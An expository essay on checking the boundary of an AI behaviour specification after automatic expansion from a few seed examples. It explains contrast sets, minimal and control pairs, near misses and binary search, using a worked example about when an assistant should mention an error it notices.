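# Contrast Sets and Minimal Pairs for Checking the Boundary of an Expanded Behaviour Specification

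## Behaviour specifications built from examples

A behaviour specification describes how an AI system should act, including what it should do when asked, what it should decline and what it should volunteer. Its makers can write it as rules, build it from examples of right and wrong behaviour, or do both. Developers then train models to follow it and grade them against it.

The published specifications are long documents. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as structured texts on what a model should and should not do across domains and stages of an interaction. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's specification combines granular rules with explicit examples of the responses the company wants. Some of the rules are hard limits that neither users nor developers can override, but many more are defaults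 that they can. For grey areas, the specification adds rubrics, which list considerations to weigh, and a fairly small number of worked examples. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* relies more on explained values and judgement. Anthropic's reason is that rules often fail to cover the situations that arise, though it concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

A worked example in OpenAI's Model Spec usually pairs one request with a compliant response and a violating one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the case of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response provides the plan, while the violating one first makes the user work through the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI often places such examples near an important decision boundary. They show which response is right for one request, but not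 what change to the request, if any, would make the other response right.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, starts from an old definition of precedent, in which an earlier case can serve later ones as an example or as a rule, and asks what a judge does when earlier cases support several rules equally well. The judge has to choose using considerations that the cases do not supply, such as justice or policy. A language model trained on examples also ends up with one of several possible readings, and influences outside the examples can determine which one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values even after identical fine-tuning.

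### How a model expands a few examples

People can carefully check a dozen behavioural examples, but writing a thousand to the same standard takes far longer, so developers have a language model write most of them. A *seed* is one of the few examples that people have checked and approved. *Expansion* is the automatic generation of many more examples from the seeds, and also refers to the resulting set.

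The closest precedent is the legal advice project in *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The project started with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts named the facts that affected which kind of answer they would find appropriate. GPT-4 was then given a question, one of these facts and a number *n*, and wrote *n* variants of the question that differed in that fact. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold user data and ran advertisements. When asked for three variants that differed in the ad providers' data collection, GPT-4 wrote one in which the providers collected no data, one in which they collected data and kept it to themselves, and one in which they collected data and shared it with the company. The variants came without answers, so crowd workers rate five kinds of response to each case, from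 a content warning to a specific answer with facts. They can also repair cases that make no sense.

Later projects have tended to start from written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used models such as GPT-5 to help build 596 grading prompts on 225 clauses of OpenAI's specification. With between two and three prompts per clause, mostly on simple everyday situations, they call the result a low-resolution view. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated training data from Anthropic's constitution. They split it into sections, had Claude draft and revise scenarios in which a user needs advice on a hard problem, and then had it rewrite each response with the relevant section in view. The trained model's misalignment rate on a set of fictional dilemmas was about 1% with that last rewrite and 19% without it. Wang and colleagues sampled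 sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's specification and generated between 277 and 720 pairs of responses for each set, with one compliant response and one violation in every pair.

The amount of human review varies. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt that Guo and Wolfe used. In Kutasov and colleagues' pipeline, Claude performs the reviewing steps.

### An assistant notices an error

An assistant in the middle of a task may notice an error that nobody asked it about and have to decide whether to mention it. Anthropic's constitution covers a very similar case. When Claude is fixing a bug for a user and notices others, it should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them, because the user probably wants the code as a whole to work.

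Suppose a developer wants a version of this behaviour that applies to any kind of work and specifies it with twelve seeds. In six of them, the assistant mentions an error that affects what the user will do with the work. In the other six, it notices an error that has no such effect and leaves it alone. Here are two of the twelve.

- A user asks the assistant to sort the rows of an expenses spreadsheet by date, and adds that the sheet goes to the accountant tonight. The tax column uses a rate of 17.5%, and the correct rate is 20%. The right response sorts the rows and adds one sentence to point out the wrong rate. It does not change the column.
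- A user pastes in rough notes from a meeting, asks for a list of the action items, and says that the notes are going in the bin afterwards. The notes misspell "schedule" twice. The right response is the list, with nothing about the spelling.

Most people who read all twelve seeds would probably see the principle, which is that the right behaviour depends on whether the error affects what the user will do with the work. A fact that changes which behaviour is right is a *deciding feature*. Other facts can also match the right behaviour without determining it. In these two seeds, the error worth mentioning is a wrong number and the error to leave alone is a spelling mistake. If the same holds for the other ten, the type of error is an *incidental feature*. A model that expands the seeds could follow either feature and still be right on every seed.

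The two readings lead to different responses in new cases, such as a misspelt client name on an invoice that is about to go out. This is a spelling mistake, but it also affects what the user is about to do. An expansion might contain hundreds of wrong figures in reports and hundreds of typos in scratch notes, all correctly labelled, but no misspelt names on invoices. Or it might contain twenty such invoices, with silence as the approved response to each. A reader of a random sample may well find nothing wrong in either set. Anyone who plans to train or grade with the expansion therefore has to check whether the line between mentioning a mistake and keeping quiet falls in the same place in the expanded set as in the seeds.

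### The terms, on the tax sheet

That line is the *boundary*, the division between cases where a behaviour is wanted and cases where it is not. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an exact version. They define a decision boundary as a partition of the space of inputs into labels, which one can write as the set of all pairs (*x*, *y*) of a case and its right answer. Around a particular case *x*, the local boundary is the set

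{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*},

where *d* measures how far apart two cases are and *ε* is some small distance. The labels are the correct ones, whatever any model would answer. For text there is no obvious choice of *d*, and Gardner and colleagues let expert judgement stand in for it.

To examine the boundary near the tax sheet, one takes that seed as the *pivot*, the starting case that one then edits. Change one fact: the sheet no longer goes to the accountant, because the user has marked it as practice data, made up for trying out the sorting function. Everything else stays as it was, wrong rate included. The error now affects nothing the user will do, so the right response sorts the rows and stops there. The original and the edited copy form a *minimal pair*, two cases that differ in one respect and call for different behaviour. (Someone who thinks that a person practising would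 still like to hear about the rate disagrees with the developer about the behaviour. The pair has at least brought the disagreement into the open.)

One pair shows where the boundary lies when one fact changes. A *contrast set* is a pivot and several small edits of it, each with its correct answer. A *control pair* is two cases that differ in a way that should not change the answer.

| Edit to the tax sheet | Right answer | What the edited case is for |
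|---|---|---|
| None | Mention the rate | Pivot |
| The sheet is practice data | Leave it alone | Minimal pair with the pivot |
| The user will delete the tax column before sending the sheet | Leave it alone | Second minimal pair, same contrast set |
| The user wants the rows sorted by amount instead of by date | Mention the rate | Control pair with the pivot |
| The user is filing the sheet away in case it is ever needed | The seeds do not determine it | Unsettled case |

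An *unsettled case*, such as the filed-away sheet, does not belong in a contrast set until someone decides what the answer should be. The written rule, "mention errors that affect what the user will do with the work", does not settle it, because nobody knows yet what the user will do.

Pairs also make it possible to measure *contrast consistency*, the share of pairs or contrast sets in which the assistant gets every case right. An assistant that mentions the wrong rate whatever the user says about the sheet gets only one case in the minimal pair right, so it scores 50% on individual cases and zero on contrast consistency.

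The developer can also train on the same edited copies. In *counterfactual augmentation*, the developer adds copies of examples to the training set, edited so that the correct answer changes. For example, the developer could add the practice-data sheet beside the original, with silence as its correct response.

All of this depends on keeping the edit small, which is harder than it sounds. In the mobile-game variants it wrote for Feng and colleagues, GPT-4 changed the ad providers' practices as intended, but it also changed the description of the company and the wording of the closing question, so two of those variants would not make a minimal pair in the strict sense.

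### Where the terms come from

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that *p* and *b* are separate phonemes in English. Mid-twentieth-century phonologists used such substitutions to work out the sound systems of languages new to them. Whether two words form a minimal pair can depend on the accent. "Bag" and "beg" are a minimal pair for many English speakers but sound the same in some accents. Similarly, the two tax sheets form a minimal pair under the developer's twelve seeds but might not under another specification.

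In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machine understanding with paired sentences called Winograd schemas. He named them after Terry Winograd, who published the first one in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Language models scored above 90% on the original schemas in 2019. Levesque also showed how such a pair can fail. If women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic, a reader can tell who or what "they" refers to without understanding the whole sentence, since pills do not get pregnant. The tax sheet has a similar weakness. If the correct response is silence whenever the words "practice data" appear in an expansion, a model can learn to react to the phrase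 without learning the reason for the silence.

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets as a way to test models, and cite Levesque's work as a forerunner. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), for which they paid crowd workers to revise texts until a different label applied. Minimal sentence pairs are now a common tool for analysing language models, but Vamvas and Sennrich caution in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) that a model's behaviour on such pairs predicts its general behaviour only under certain conditions.

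### Contrast items and adversarial examples

Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the methodological opposite of the edited cases in a contrast set, though the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is an edit that changes the model's answer while the right answer stays the same. For example, if adding a friendly closing line to the request about the accountant's sheet makes the assistant keep quiet about the tax rate, the edited request is an adversarial example. The practice-data edit changes the right answer, regardless of how any model responds, so an assistant fails on it by keeping its original response.

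Control pairs are closely related to adversarial examples, because any control pair becomes one if a model gets the pivot right and the edited copy wrong. But the developer writes the pair without knowing whether that will happen.

Work on specifications also uses "adversarial" in a looser sense. Wang and colleagues call their data generation method adversarial because one model searches for requests that will lead another to commit a violation. They keep a request only if the second model fails on it. These requests may well lie near the boundary, but which ones enter the set depends on the weaknesses of the models used. The practice-data sheet gets its label from the seeds alone, so a developer can compare it with an expanded set before training anything and see which answer the most similar examples have.

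## Why automatic expansion covers typical cases and leaves the boundary open

A developer who searches an expanded set for cases like the practice-data sheet will often find none. Expansion mostly produces more of what the seeds contain, and developers choose seeds and generate, filter and review cases in ways that each leave few cases near the boundary.

### Four seeds and 600 cases

Suppose we could score how much an error matters to what the user will do with the work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a great deal), though real errors have no such score. This example uses four of the twelve seeds. The assistant should leave alone two typos in throwaway notes, scored 0.1 and 0.2, and mention two wrong figures in documents about to go out, scored 0.8 and 0.9. If the assistant mentions only errors above some threshold, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the right answer on all four seeds.

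The set of all rules that fit the examples is the *version space*. Here it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so it is 0.6 wide. (Strictly it is larger, because the rule based on the type of error also fits the four seeds.)

Now a model writes 600 new cases, 150 from each seed, and their scores scatter around the seed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A case written from the seed at 0.2 scores above 0.3 only if it lands more than two standard deviations above the seed. About 2.3% do, or 3.4 cases out of 150. The seed at 0.8 produces as many cases below 0.7, and the outer two seeds contribute practically none, so about 7 of the 600 cases fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

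Two assistants, one with its line at 0.35 and the other at 0.65, behave differently over 30% of the scale. But the expected number of cases between their lines in the expanded set is only 0.4, and about two times in three the set contains none. Both assistants would then score 100% on it.

The 600 cases narrow the version space somewhat. On average, the highest "leave alone" case is at about 0.33 and the lowest "mention" case is at about 0.67, which leaves a gap of 0.34. Another 600 cases would reduce the gap to about 0.31.

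These results all depend on the standard deviation of 0.05. If it were 0.15, about 100 cases would fall in the middle stretch and the two assistants would disagree on about 60 of them. The results of a real expansion therefore depend heavily on how far its cases are from the seeds and how far apart the seeds are.

### People teach with clear examples

In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu had 31 people teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant laid out photographs along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and marked each one as graspable or not. They then held up cards for the robot, having been told to use as few as they felt necessary. The robot was not actually learning. Twenty began with the most graspable object, six with the least and five with some other object. Nobody began in or near the region where their own labels changed.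 When asked why, most participants said they wanted to start with clear examples.

People who write seeds probably also choose clear cases, since these are quick to write and easy for a colleague to approve. But clear cases are an inefficient way to teach a threshold. Two cases, the nearest on each side, are enough to fix a threshold, and on a one-dimensional scale they are a minimal pair.

Khan and colleagues have a good defence of their participants, though. Suppose that the learner does not know which feature matters and picks at random among the rules that fit. It sees one positive case at *a* and one negative case at *b*, and the true line is at ½. Its expected error is

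*R* = [(½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)],

where *c* is the total amount by which the two cases differ in features that do not matter. With *c* = 1, clear cases at 0 and 1 give an error of 37.5%. Close cases at 0.45 and 0.55 give 46%, hardly better than guessing, because the learner usually settles on the wrong feature. If the two cases match in everything else, *c* is 0 and the order reverses, with 2.5% for the close pair and 25% for the clear one. So clear seeds are a sensible way to show which feature matters. Close cases are much better at showing where the line is, but only if their author holds everything else still.

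### Models write typical cases

Language models often give the same answer when varied answers would be just as good. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts that called for a uniform choice. On some of these prompts, the gap in the model's internal scores exceeded 14 nats, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, cannot close a gap that large within the range the API permits.

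Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the problem to the people who rate model outputs. They propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar-sounding text over less familiar text that is equally correct. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed how probable each response was under two base models, which have had no instruction training. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. A difference of one standard deviation in log-probability multiplied that response's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 with one base model and 1.47 with the other.

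Four more preference datasets showed the same tendency, and the preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This check is weaker because it does not control for correctness, and because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. Preference training usually maximises a reward minus a penalty, weighted by *β*, for moving away from the base model. If the reward includes typicality with weight *α*, then among equally good responses the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to the power

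*γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

Suppose a base model, when prompted for an error to leave alone, writes a typo in scratch notes 90% of the time and something less obvious the other 10%. If *α* equals *β*, the power is 2, and the less obvious case falls from 10% of outputs to about 1.2%.

However, typicality bias in preference data cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at successive training stages of one 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the drop therefore came before preference training.

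Models do not always vary less than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers to the same prompt match when they come from a model and when they come from people. On survey questions, three of four small open models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. On programming problems, the study compared how similar two solutions were, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so in some cases the models' solutions varied more than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human data moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. A developer with twelve seeds does not have that much data, and if the human data consisted mostly of clear cases, a model that matched it perfectly would also write mostly clear cases.

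### More variety is not the same as closer cases

One easy way to get more varied output, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to ask a model for several responses at once, together with their probabilities. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They also had two models write 1,000 maths problems each and trained three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, which is the ordinary way to generate such data, and rose to 37.5% with the best variant of their method.

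Requesting a batch helps even without the probabilities. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) generated 500 software requirements per label for four classification tasks, requesting either one or twenty per prompt. In the batches, repeated phrasing fell by 25–28% and the average similarity between texts by 22–28%. Classifiers trained on the batches scored 6 to 43.8 points higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But automatically tuning the prompt to maximise diversity improved the classifiers on only some tasks.

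Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, built datasets at seven levels of diversity and fine-tuned three models on each. More diverse data generally gave a lower test loss, though never as low as real data. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, instead had a model rewrite real text, and report that the rewritten data keeps the diversity of the originals, which prompting from scratch tends to lose.

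These results all concern diversity, and some also cover downstream accuracy. None of them measures how close a case is to a boundary. An expansion of the four seeds could cover shopping lists, lecture notes and chat logs, with new wording each time, while every trivial error sat at 0.1 and every serious one at 0.9. It would score well on any of these diversity measures, but the version space would still be 0.6 wide.

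### What the filters throw away

Pipelines usually discard some of what the generator writes. If a filter drops cases that graders disagree on, it will mostly drop cases near the boundary, because graders disagree most about those.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) shows this clearly. Its system trains guardrails, classifiers that check an assistant's conduct against a policy. GPT-5-mini writes cases near the boundary of a written rule, each with an intended label. One copy of the model then argues for that label to two other copies, which act as judges. If both judges accept the label, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise GPT-5-mini rewrites the case based on their objections, and the system discards it after a fixed number of failures.

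One of their rules covers customers who repeat or rephrase the same message three times. The generator wrote a case in which a customer asks about a parlay, a single bet made up of several "legs". The customer asks whether adding legs raises the payout, then whether adding legs lowers it, then whether removing legs lowers it. The judges disagreed about whether this was one question asked three times. The rewritten case keeps two of those questions and ends with a different one, about cashing out before the games finish. The new case is easier to label, but it no longer includes the point on which the judges disagreed.

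Such a filter is hard to do without, since accuracy on human-labelled test data fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when Mazza and Levi trained on the unchecked cases. A developer could keep most of the filter's benefit and lose less by sending the rejected cases to a person, since many of them are probably unsettled and should be decided.

Cases are also lost for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Generation sometimes fails, and one 2026 pipeline silently dropped a fifth of its prompts. Filters for near-duplicates are especially risky for minimal pairs. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, removed generated texts until no two had an estimated overlap above 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the same filter would delete either the tax sheet or its practice-data copy, because the two share nearly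 all their words.

The damage grows if developers use the output of one expansion as the seeds for the next. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates repeated rounds of generation on artificial data that includes a small minority cluster. In each round, a filter keeps whatever resembles a local reference sample. When each round's output replaced the previous data, the minority cluster disappeared completely at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and almost completely at 500. When the old data was kept, the cluster shrank but survived. A single expansion from the original seeds should do less harm than repeated rounds.

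### What a random sample shows the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 of the 600 cases, chosen at random. There is about a 54% chance that they see none of the seven from the middle stretch. They would need to read about 210 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The chance of finding a case on which the assistants with lines at 0.35 and 0.65 disagree is about 3%.

### Five labelled midpoints

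Suppose the developer's boundary, which nobody has written down, is at 0.42. It takes far less work to write a case in the middle of the gap and have a person decide the right answer. Either answer removes half of the version space.

| Case written at | Developer's answer | Thresholds that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | Mention | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.35 | Leave alone | 0.35 to 0.5 |
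| 0.425 | Mention | 0.35 to 0.425 |
| 0.3875 | Leave alone | 0.3875 to 0.425 |
| 0.40625 | Leave alone | 0.40625 to 0.425 |

Five answers shrink the gap from 0.6 to 0.6/2⁵, or about 0.02. The first answer alone shrinks it to 0.3, a slightly larger reduction than the 600 expanded cases produced.

This procedure is binary search. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that, in general, learning a threshold to within an error of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* labels when the cases arrive at random, and on the order of log(1/*ε*) when the learner chooses them. Matching the five midpoints would take about a hundred random cases, even if those cases were spread evenly over the whole scale.

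Nobody can write an error that matters exactly 0.3875, but when a rule depends on a known number, a program can place cases that precisely. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark of decisions by language models, includes purchases with a spending limit, and its generator changes only the shipping fee to move the total from one cent below the limit to one cent above. For the tax sheet, the developer has to rely on order instead. Most people could agree that the wrong rate matters most in the sheet for the accountant, less in the sheet the user is filing away, and least in the practice data. Binary search needs only that ordering. The filed-away sheet is a natural first midpoint, and the search stops when nobody can think of a case between the last two.

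A bigger problem is that one wrong answer can ruin the search. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey of methods in which the learner chooses what to ask, warns that binary search works poorly with even a little noise in the labels. If the developer carelessly answers "leave alone" at 0.5, the search continues only between 0.5 and 0.8. The next four answers are all "mention", and the search ends with a gap of 0.02 just above 0.5, although the true line is at 0.42. A run of identical answers like that is a reason to recheck the first midpoint, preferably with somebody else.

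According to the survey, the large saving typically disappears when none of the rules being considered is the true one. If the developer also cares whether the user has time to fix the error, no single importance threshold is right, but the search will still settle on one.

### Stronger generators and requests for edge cases

A better generator might not cluster around the seeds, and a developer can ask for edge cases. The 2026 evidence on this is mixed.

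Mazza and Levi's results are the best support for requesting boundary cases. They requested 1,000 for each of four tasks and used them to fine-tune GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. On human-labelled tests, its accuracy on the repetition rule rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and on all four tasks it matched or beat GPT-5-mini, the model that had generated the training data. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, the company that develops the system. Their ablations vary the range of topics and the label check but not the request for boundary cases, so it is hard to tell how much that request contributed.

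Lago and colleagues tested such a request more directly by comparing four prompts, from bare instructions to an explicit request for ambiguous examples. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tracked its confidence in the right label of every example during training. Examples on which that confidence swings widely tend to lie near the decision boundary. The more elaborate prompts did not reliably increase these swings, and most of the generated sentiment and emotion datasets were easier to learn than the human-written ones. But the swings are an indirect measure of closeness to the boundary, and the generators were open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

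A frontier model may well write good cases at 0.5 on request. It might also interpret "edge case" as an unusual case, such as a wrong dose on a hospital chart, which is rare in office work but far from the boundary. That misunderstanding is easy to correct. Labelling the cases is harder because the seeds do not determine the answer at 0.5. However capable the generator is, it has to take the answer from the written rule or from its own training. In Mazza and Levi's system, the starting examples have no labels at all, and GPT-5-mini's interpretation of the rule decides every case. A stronger model will probably apply its interpretation more consistently, but if that interpretation puts the boundary in the wrong place, the consistent errors will be harder to spot than scattered mistakes.

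Asking the generator for edge cases is still useful because it gives a reviewer disagreements to find. Suppose the generator's boundary is at 0.35, the developer's is at 0.65, and the generator writes 100 cases spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The generator and developer disagree on the 75 cases that fall between their boundaries. A developer who labels ten randomly chosen cases without seeing the generator's answers should expect to disagree with seven or eight of those answers.

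## Choosing which features to vary

The threshold example put every error on a single scale of importance. Real cases differ in dozens of facts, and whoever writes the pairs has to choose which facts to change. A pair tests only the fact that differs between its two cases. An assistant that handles both the tax sheet and its practice-data copy correctly probably considers what the user will do with the sheet. It may still ignore every spelling mistake, and this pair wouldn't show that, because both sheets contain the same wrong number.

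### Comparing seeds and asking their authors

A good place to start is two seeds with opposite answers. The tax sheet and the meeting notes differ in at least five ways.

| Feature | Tax sheet | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the work | The user relies on it for tax | It goes in the bin |
| Who else sees it | The accountant | Nobody |
| Type of error | Wrong number | Misspelling |
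| Layout | Table | Rough notes |
| Task | Sort the rows | List the action items |

Any of the five features could explain the different answers. To separate them, the developer changes one at a time and asks the seed's author for the right response. For example, one edit replaces the wrong rate with a misspelt supplier name, which the accountant will copy onto a payment. The author still wants the assistant to mention the error, so the type of error is incidental, at least in this case. The practice-data edit changes the answer, but it changes both the consequences and the audience, the first two rows of the table. A third version can separate these by having the user copy the figures into their own tax return and show the sheet to nobody. If the author still wants the assistant to mention the error, the answer depends on the consequences rather than the audience.

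Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a similar procedure for organisations that give their written procedures to AI systems. They pair a case where a rule works with one where it fails, then look for the smallest set of variables that explains the difference. Under one of their rules, staff show an upset customer empathy before discussing a solution. This fails with a customer who wants to know the refund amount and finds repeated empathy aggravating. They split any pair that contains several explanatory variables. When a pair contains none, the second case is usually just the rule with a "not" in front.

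Li and Zhao also want the variable phrased as a question with definite answers. Staff who are told "empathy was wrong" learn only to avoid empathy, whereas they can ask "does this customer need acknowledgment or a remedy?" about the next customer. An author's reasons should take the same form, because a developer can find something to edit by asking "what will the user do with the notes?" but not from being told "the typo isn't important". Li and Zhao present their method as a proposal for others to test, and they trace parts of it to older techniques. One is the repertory grid, an interview method from psychologist George Kelly, in which the interviewer typically shows a person three items and asks how two are alike and differ from the third. It would work equally well with three seeds.

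Comparing seeds reveals only the features that differ between them. If no user in the twelve seeds asks the assistant to keep its comments to itself, a table of differences will not include that request, though a person might still think of it.

In workshops held by Feng and colleagues, for example, groups of three or four lawyers explained what their judgements depended on and commented on each other's reasons. For the mobile-game question, they named five features: where the company operates, what the ad providers collect, what kind of data is involved, how the terms of service are worded, and whether any players are minors, although the question does not mention the players' ages.

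GPT-4 then wrote variants that changed these features, for crowd workers to judge. The project illustrates the process with examples but does not measure whether the resulting cases cover the boundary well, and its team was still looking for a way to tell when it had enough judgements. It shows that experts can name features, but not that their judgements depend on those features. A developer can check this with little effort by changing a named feature in a case and asking the same expert to judge the case again.

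### Near misses and control pairs

Changing one fact at a time is an old idea in AI. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970) introduced the *near miss*, a case that falls outside a concept but closely resembles cases inside it. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2021) explains the term with toy arches. A tower of cubes is a far miss, and two touching pillars under a roof are a near miss.

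In *Lecture 15*, a 2010 MIT class, Winston explains the learning procedure. The program starts with a description of one arch, in which two upright blocks support a third. The teacher then presents the same blocks with the third no longer resting on the uprights and says this is not an arch. Since only one kind of relation has changed, the program replaces "support" with "must support". Next, the teacher pushes the uprights together and says this is not an arch either, so the program adds "must not touch".

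The next three cases also change one thing each, but they are still arches. The top block is red, then blue, then a wedge. The program learns from these that colour does not matter and that a wedge will do as well as a brick. Winston points out that near misses always narrow the program's description, and further examples of arches always widen it. Without the last three cases, the description would still specify a white brick on top.

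Each of those three arches forms a control pair with the original, and a behaviour specification needs control pairs for the same reason. Suppose an assistant mentions an error only when the case matches the tax seed in every detail. It would pass every minimal pair built on that seed, because any edit makes it stay silent and silence is the right response to every edited case in those pairs. Here is how four assistants would do on two minimal pairs (the sheet is practice data; the user will delete the tax column) and two control pairs (the user wants the rows sorted by amount; the error is a misspelt supplier name).

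| When the assistant mentions an error | Minimal pairs passed | Control pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Only in exact copies of the tax seed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Whenever the error is a wrong number | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| When it affects what the user will do | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The supplier's name is the more useful of the two controls. Most assistants will handle a different sort order, but the type of error correlates with the answer in the seeds, so a model could easily have learned to rely on it by mistake. Control pairs should mostly change incidental features that correlate with the answer.

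*Variation theory*, an account of human learning from education research, leads to the same advice. According to this theory, people notice a feature when it varies while the rest stays constant, and they need to see variation in both the defining features of a concept and the superficial ones. Students who see triangles in several orientations can work out that a shape with three sides is a triangle whichever way it is turned.

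### Features a model has already picked up

Models can rely on features that no seed author would think of. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) presents MOCHA, a tool that looks for these features in the model. A person labels some sentences, and a program finds readable word patterns that fit the labels. GPT-4o then slightly edits a labelled sentence so that it still matches the pattern but belongs in a different category. For instance, if the program recognises restaurant reviews about the food by words like "delicious" and "good", GPT-4o might turn "Breakfast was delicious" into a complaint that breakfast was good but overpriced. If the person agrees that the new sentence is about price, the pattern cannot be what decides the category.

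One participant, sorting sentences from tales by emotion, saw that the program had learned to recognise fear by the word "sister". After the participant labelled sentences that mentioned sisters but were not fearful, the program switched to patterns based on "frighten", "small" and, less obviously, "stand".

Eighteen people tried MOCHA. When the program learned from their labelled counterfactuals as well as the real sentences, its average F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The score improved for 16 of the 18 but fell from 0.92 to 0.78 for the participant with the best starting score. This comparison is weak evidence for variation theory itself, since adding almost any correctly labelled sentences might have helped. Participants got through batches of edited sentences significantly faster when MOCHA greyed out the unchanged words, but not when it showed the same kind of edits in plain text.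 Anyone who asks a seed's author to judge an edited case should probably highlight the edit.

An earlier study, *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2024), provides the missing comparison, testing this way of generating counterfactuals against five alternatives. It simulated the labelling with datasets whose labels were already known. These are the F1 scores on Yelp reviews with GPT-4o as the classifier.

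| Labelled reviews | Random reviews, no counterfactuals | Counterfactuals without variation theory | Counterfactuals with variation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 70 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 120 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

With ten labels, choosing what to hold constant made the difference between a large gain and none. The advantage had mostly disappeared by 50 to 70 labels, perhaps because later counterfactuals repeated earlier patterns. A developer with twelve seeds is close to the number of labels at which the method helped most, although sorting reviews by topic is simpler than deciding when to speak up.

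The edits also needed checking. According to GPT-4o, 98% of the edited Yelp reviews gained the intended new category, but only 45% lost the old one. An edited review that covers both food and price has not crossed the boundary between them, so it would make a poor minimal pair. For a smaller classifier with ten labels, removing all three of the study's filters reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.10.

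A developer can apply the same idea to an expanded set by finding the words that best predict its labels. If "accountant" nearly always appears with a "mention" label, the next pair should keep the accountant and make the error harmless.

### Sixteen cases and 32 edits

The effect of a fact can depend on other facts. HYPO, a legal reasoning program, provides an example from trade secret law. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes how HYPO creates cases by modifying existing ones, much as judges do to test a lawyer's argument. The program represents about 30 *dimensions*, such as the number of outsiders to whom a company has disclosed its secret, and which direction on each favours the company. Midland-Ross lost its case after telling 100 people, while Data General won after telling 6,000, all of them under nondisclosure agreements. Raising the number from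 5 to 150 could therefore defeat one company's claim and make no difference to another's. HYPO is designed to create such conflicts by adding a second fact that favours the other side.

The assistant's behaviour can have exceptions like this. Suppose the developer's list contains four yes-or-no features:

- The error affects what the user will do with the work.
- The error is a wrong number.
- The work is a table.
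- The user has asked for no comments.

Four features with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 possible cases. Each case has four one-feature edits, and each edit joins two cases, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 different edits. One pivot tests four of them.

Suppose also that the developer would want the assistant to respect a request for no comments even when an error matters, but has never said so. The developer uses the meeting notes as the first pivot and the tax sheet as the second.

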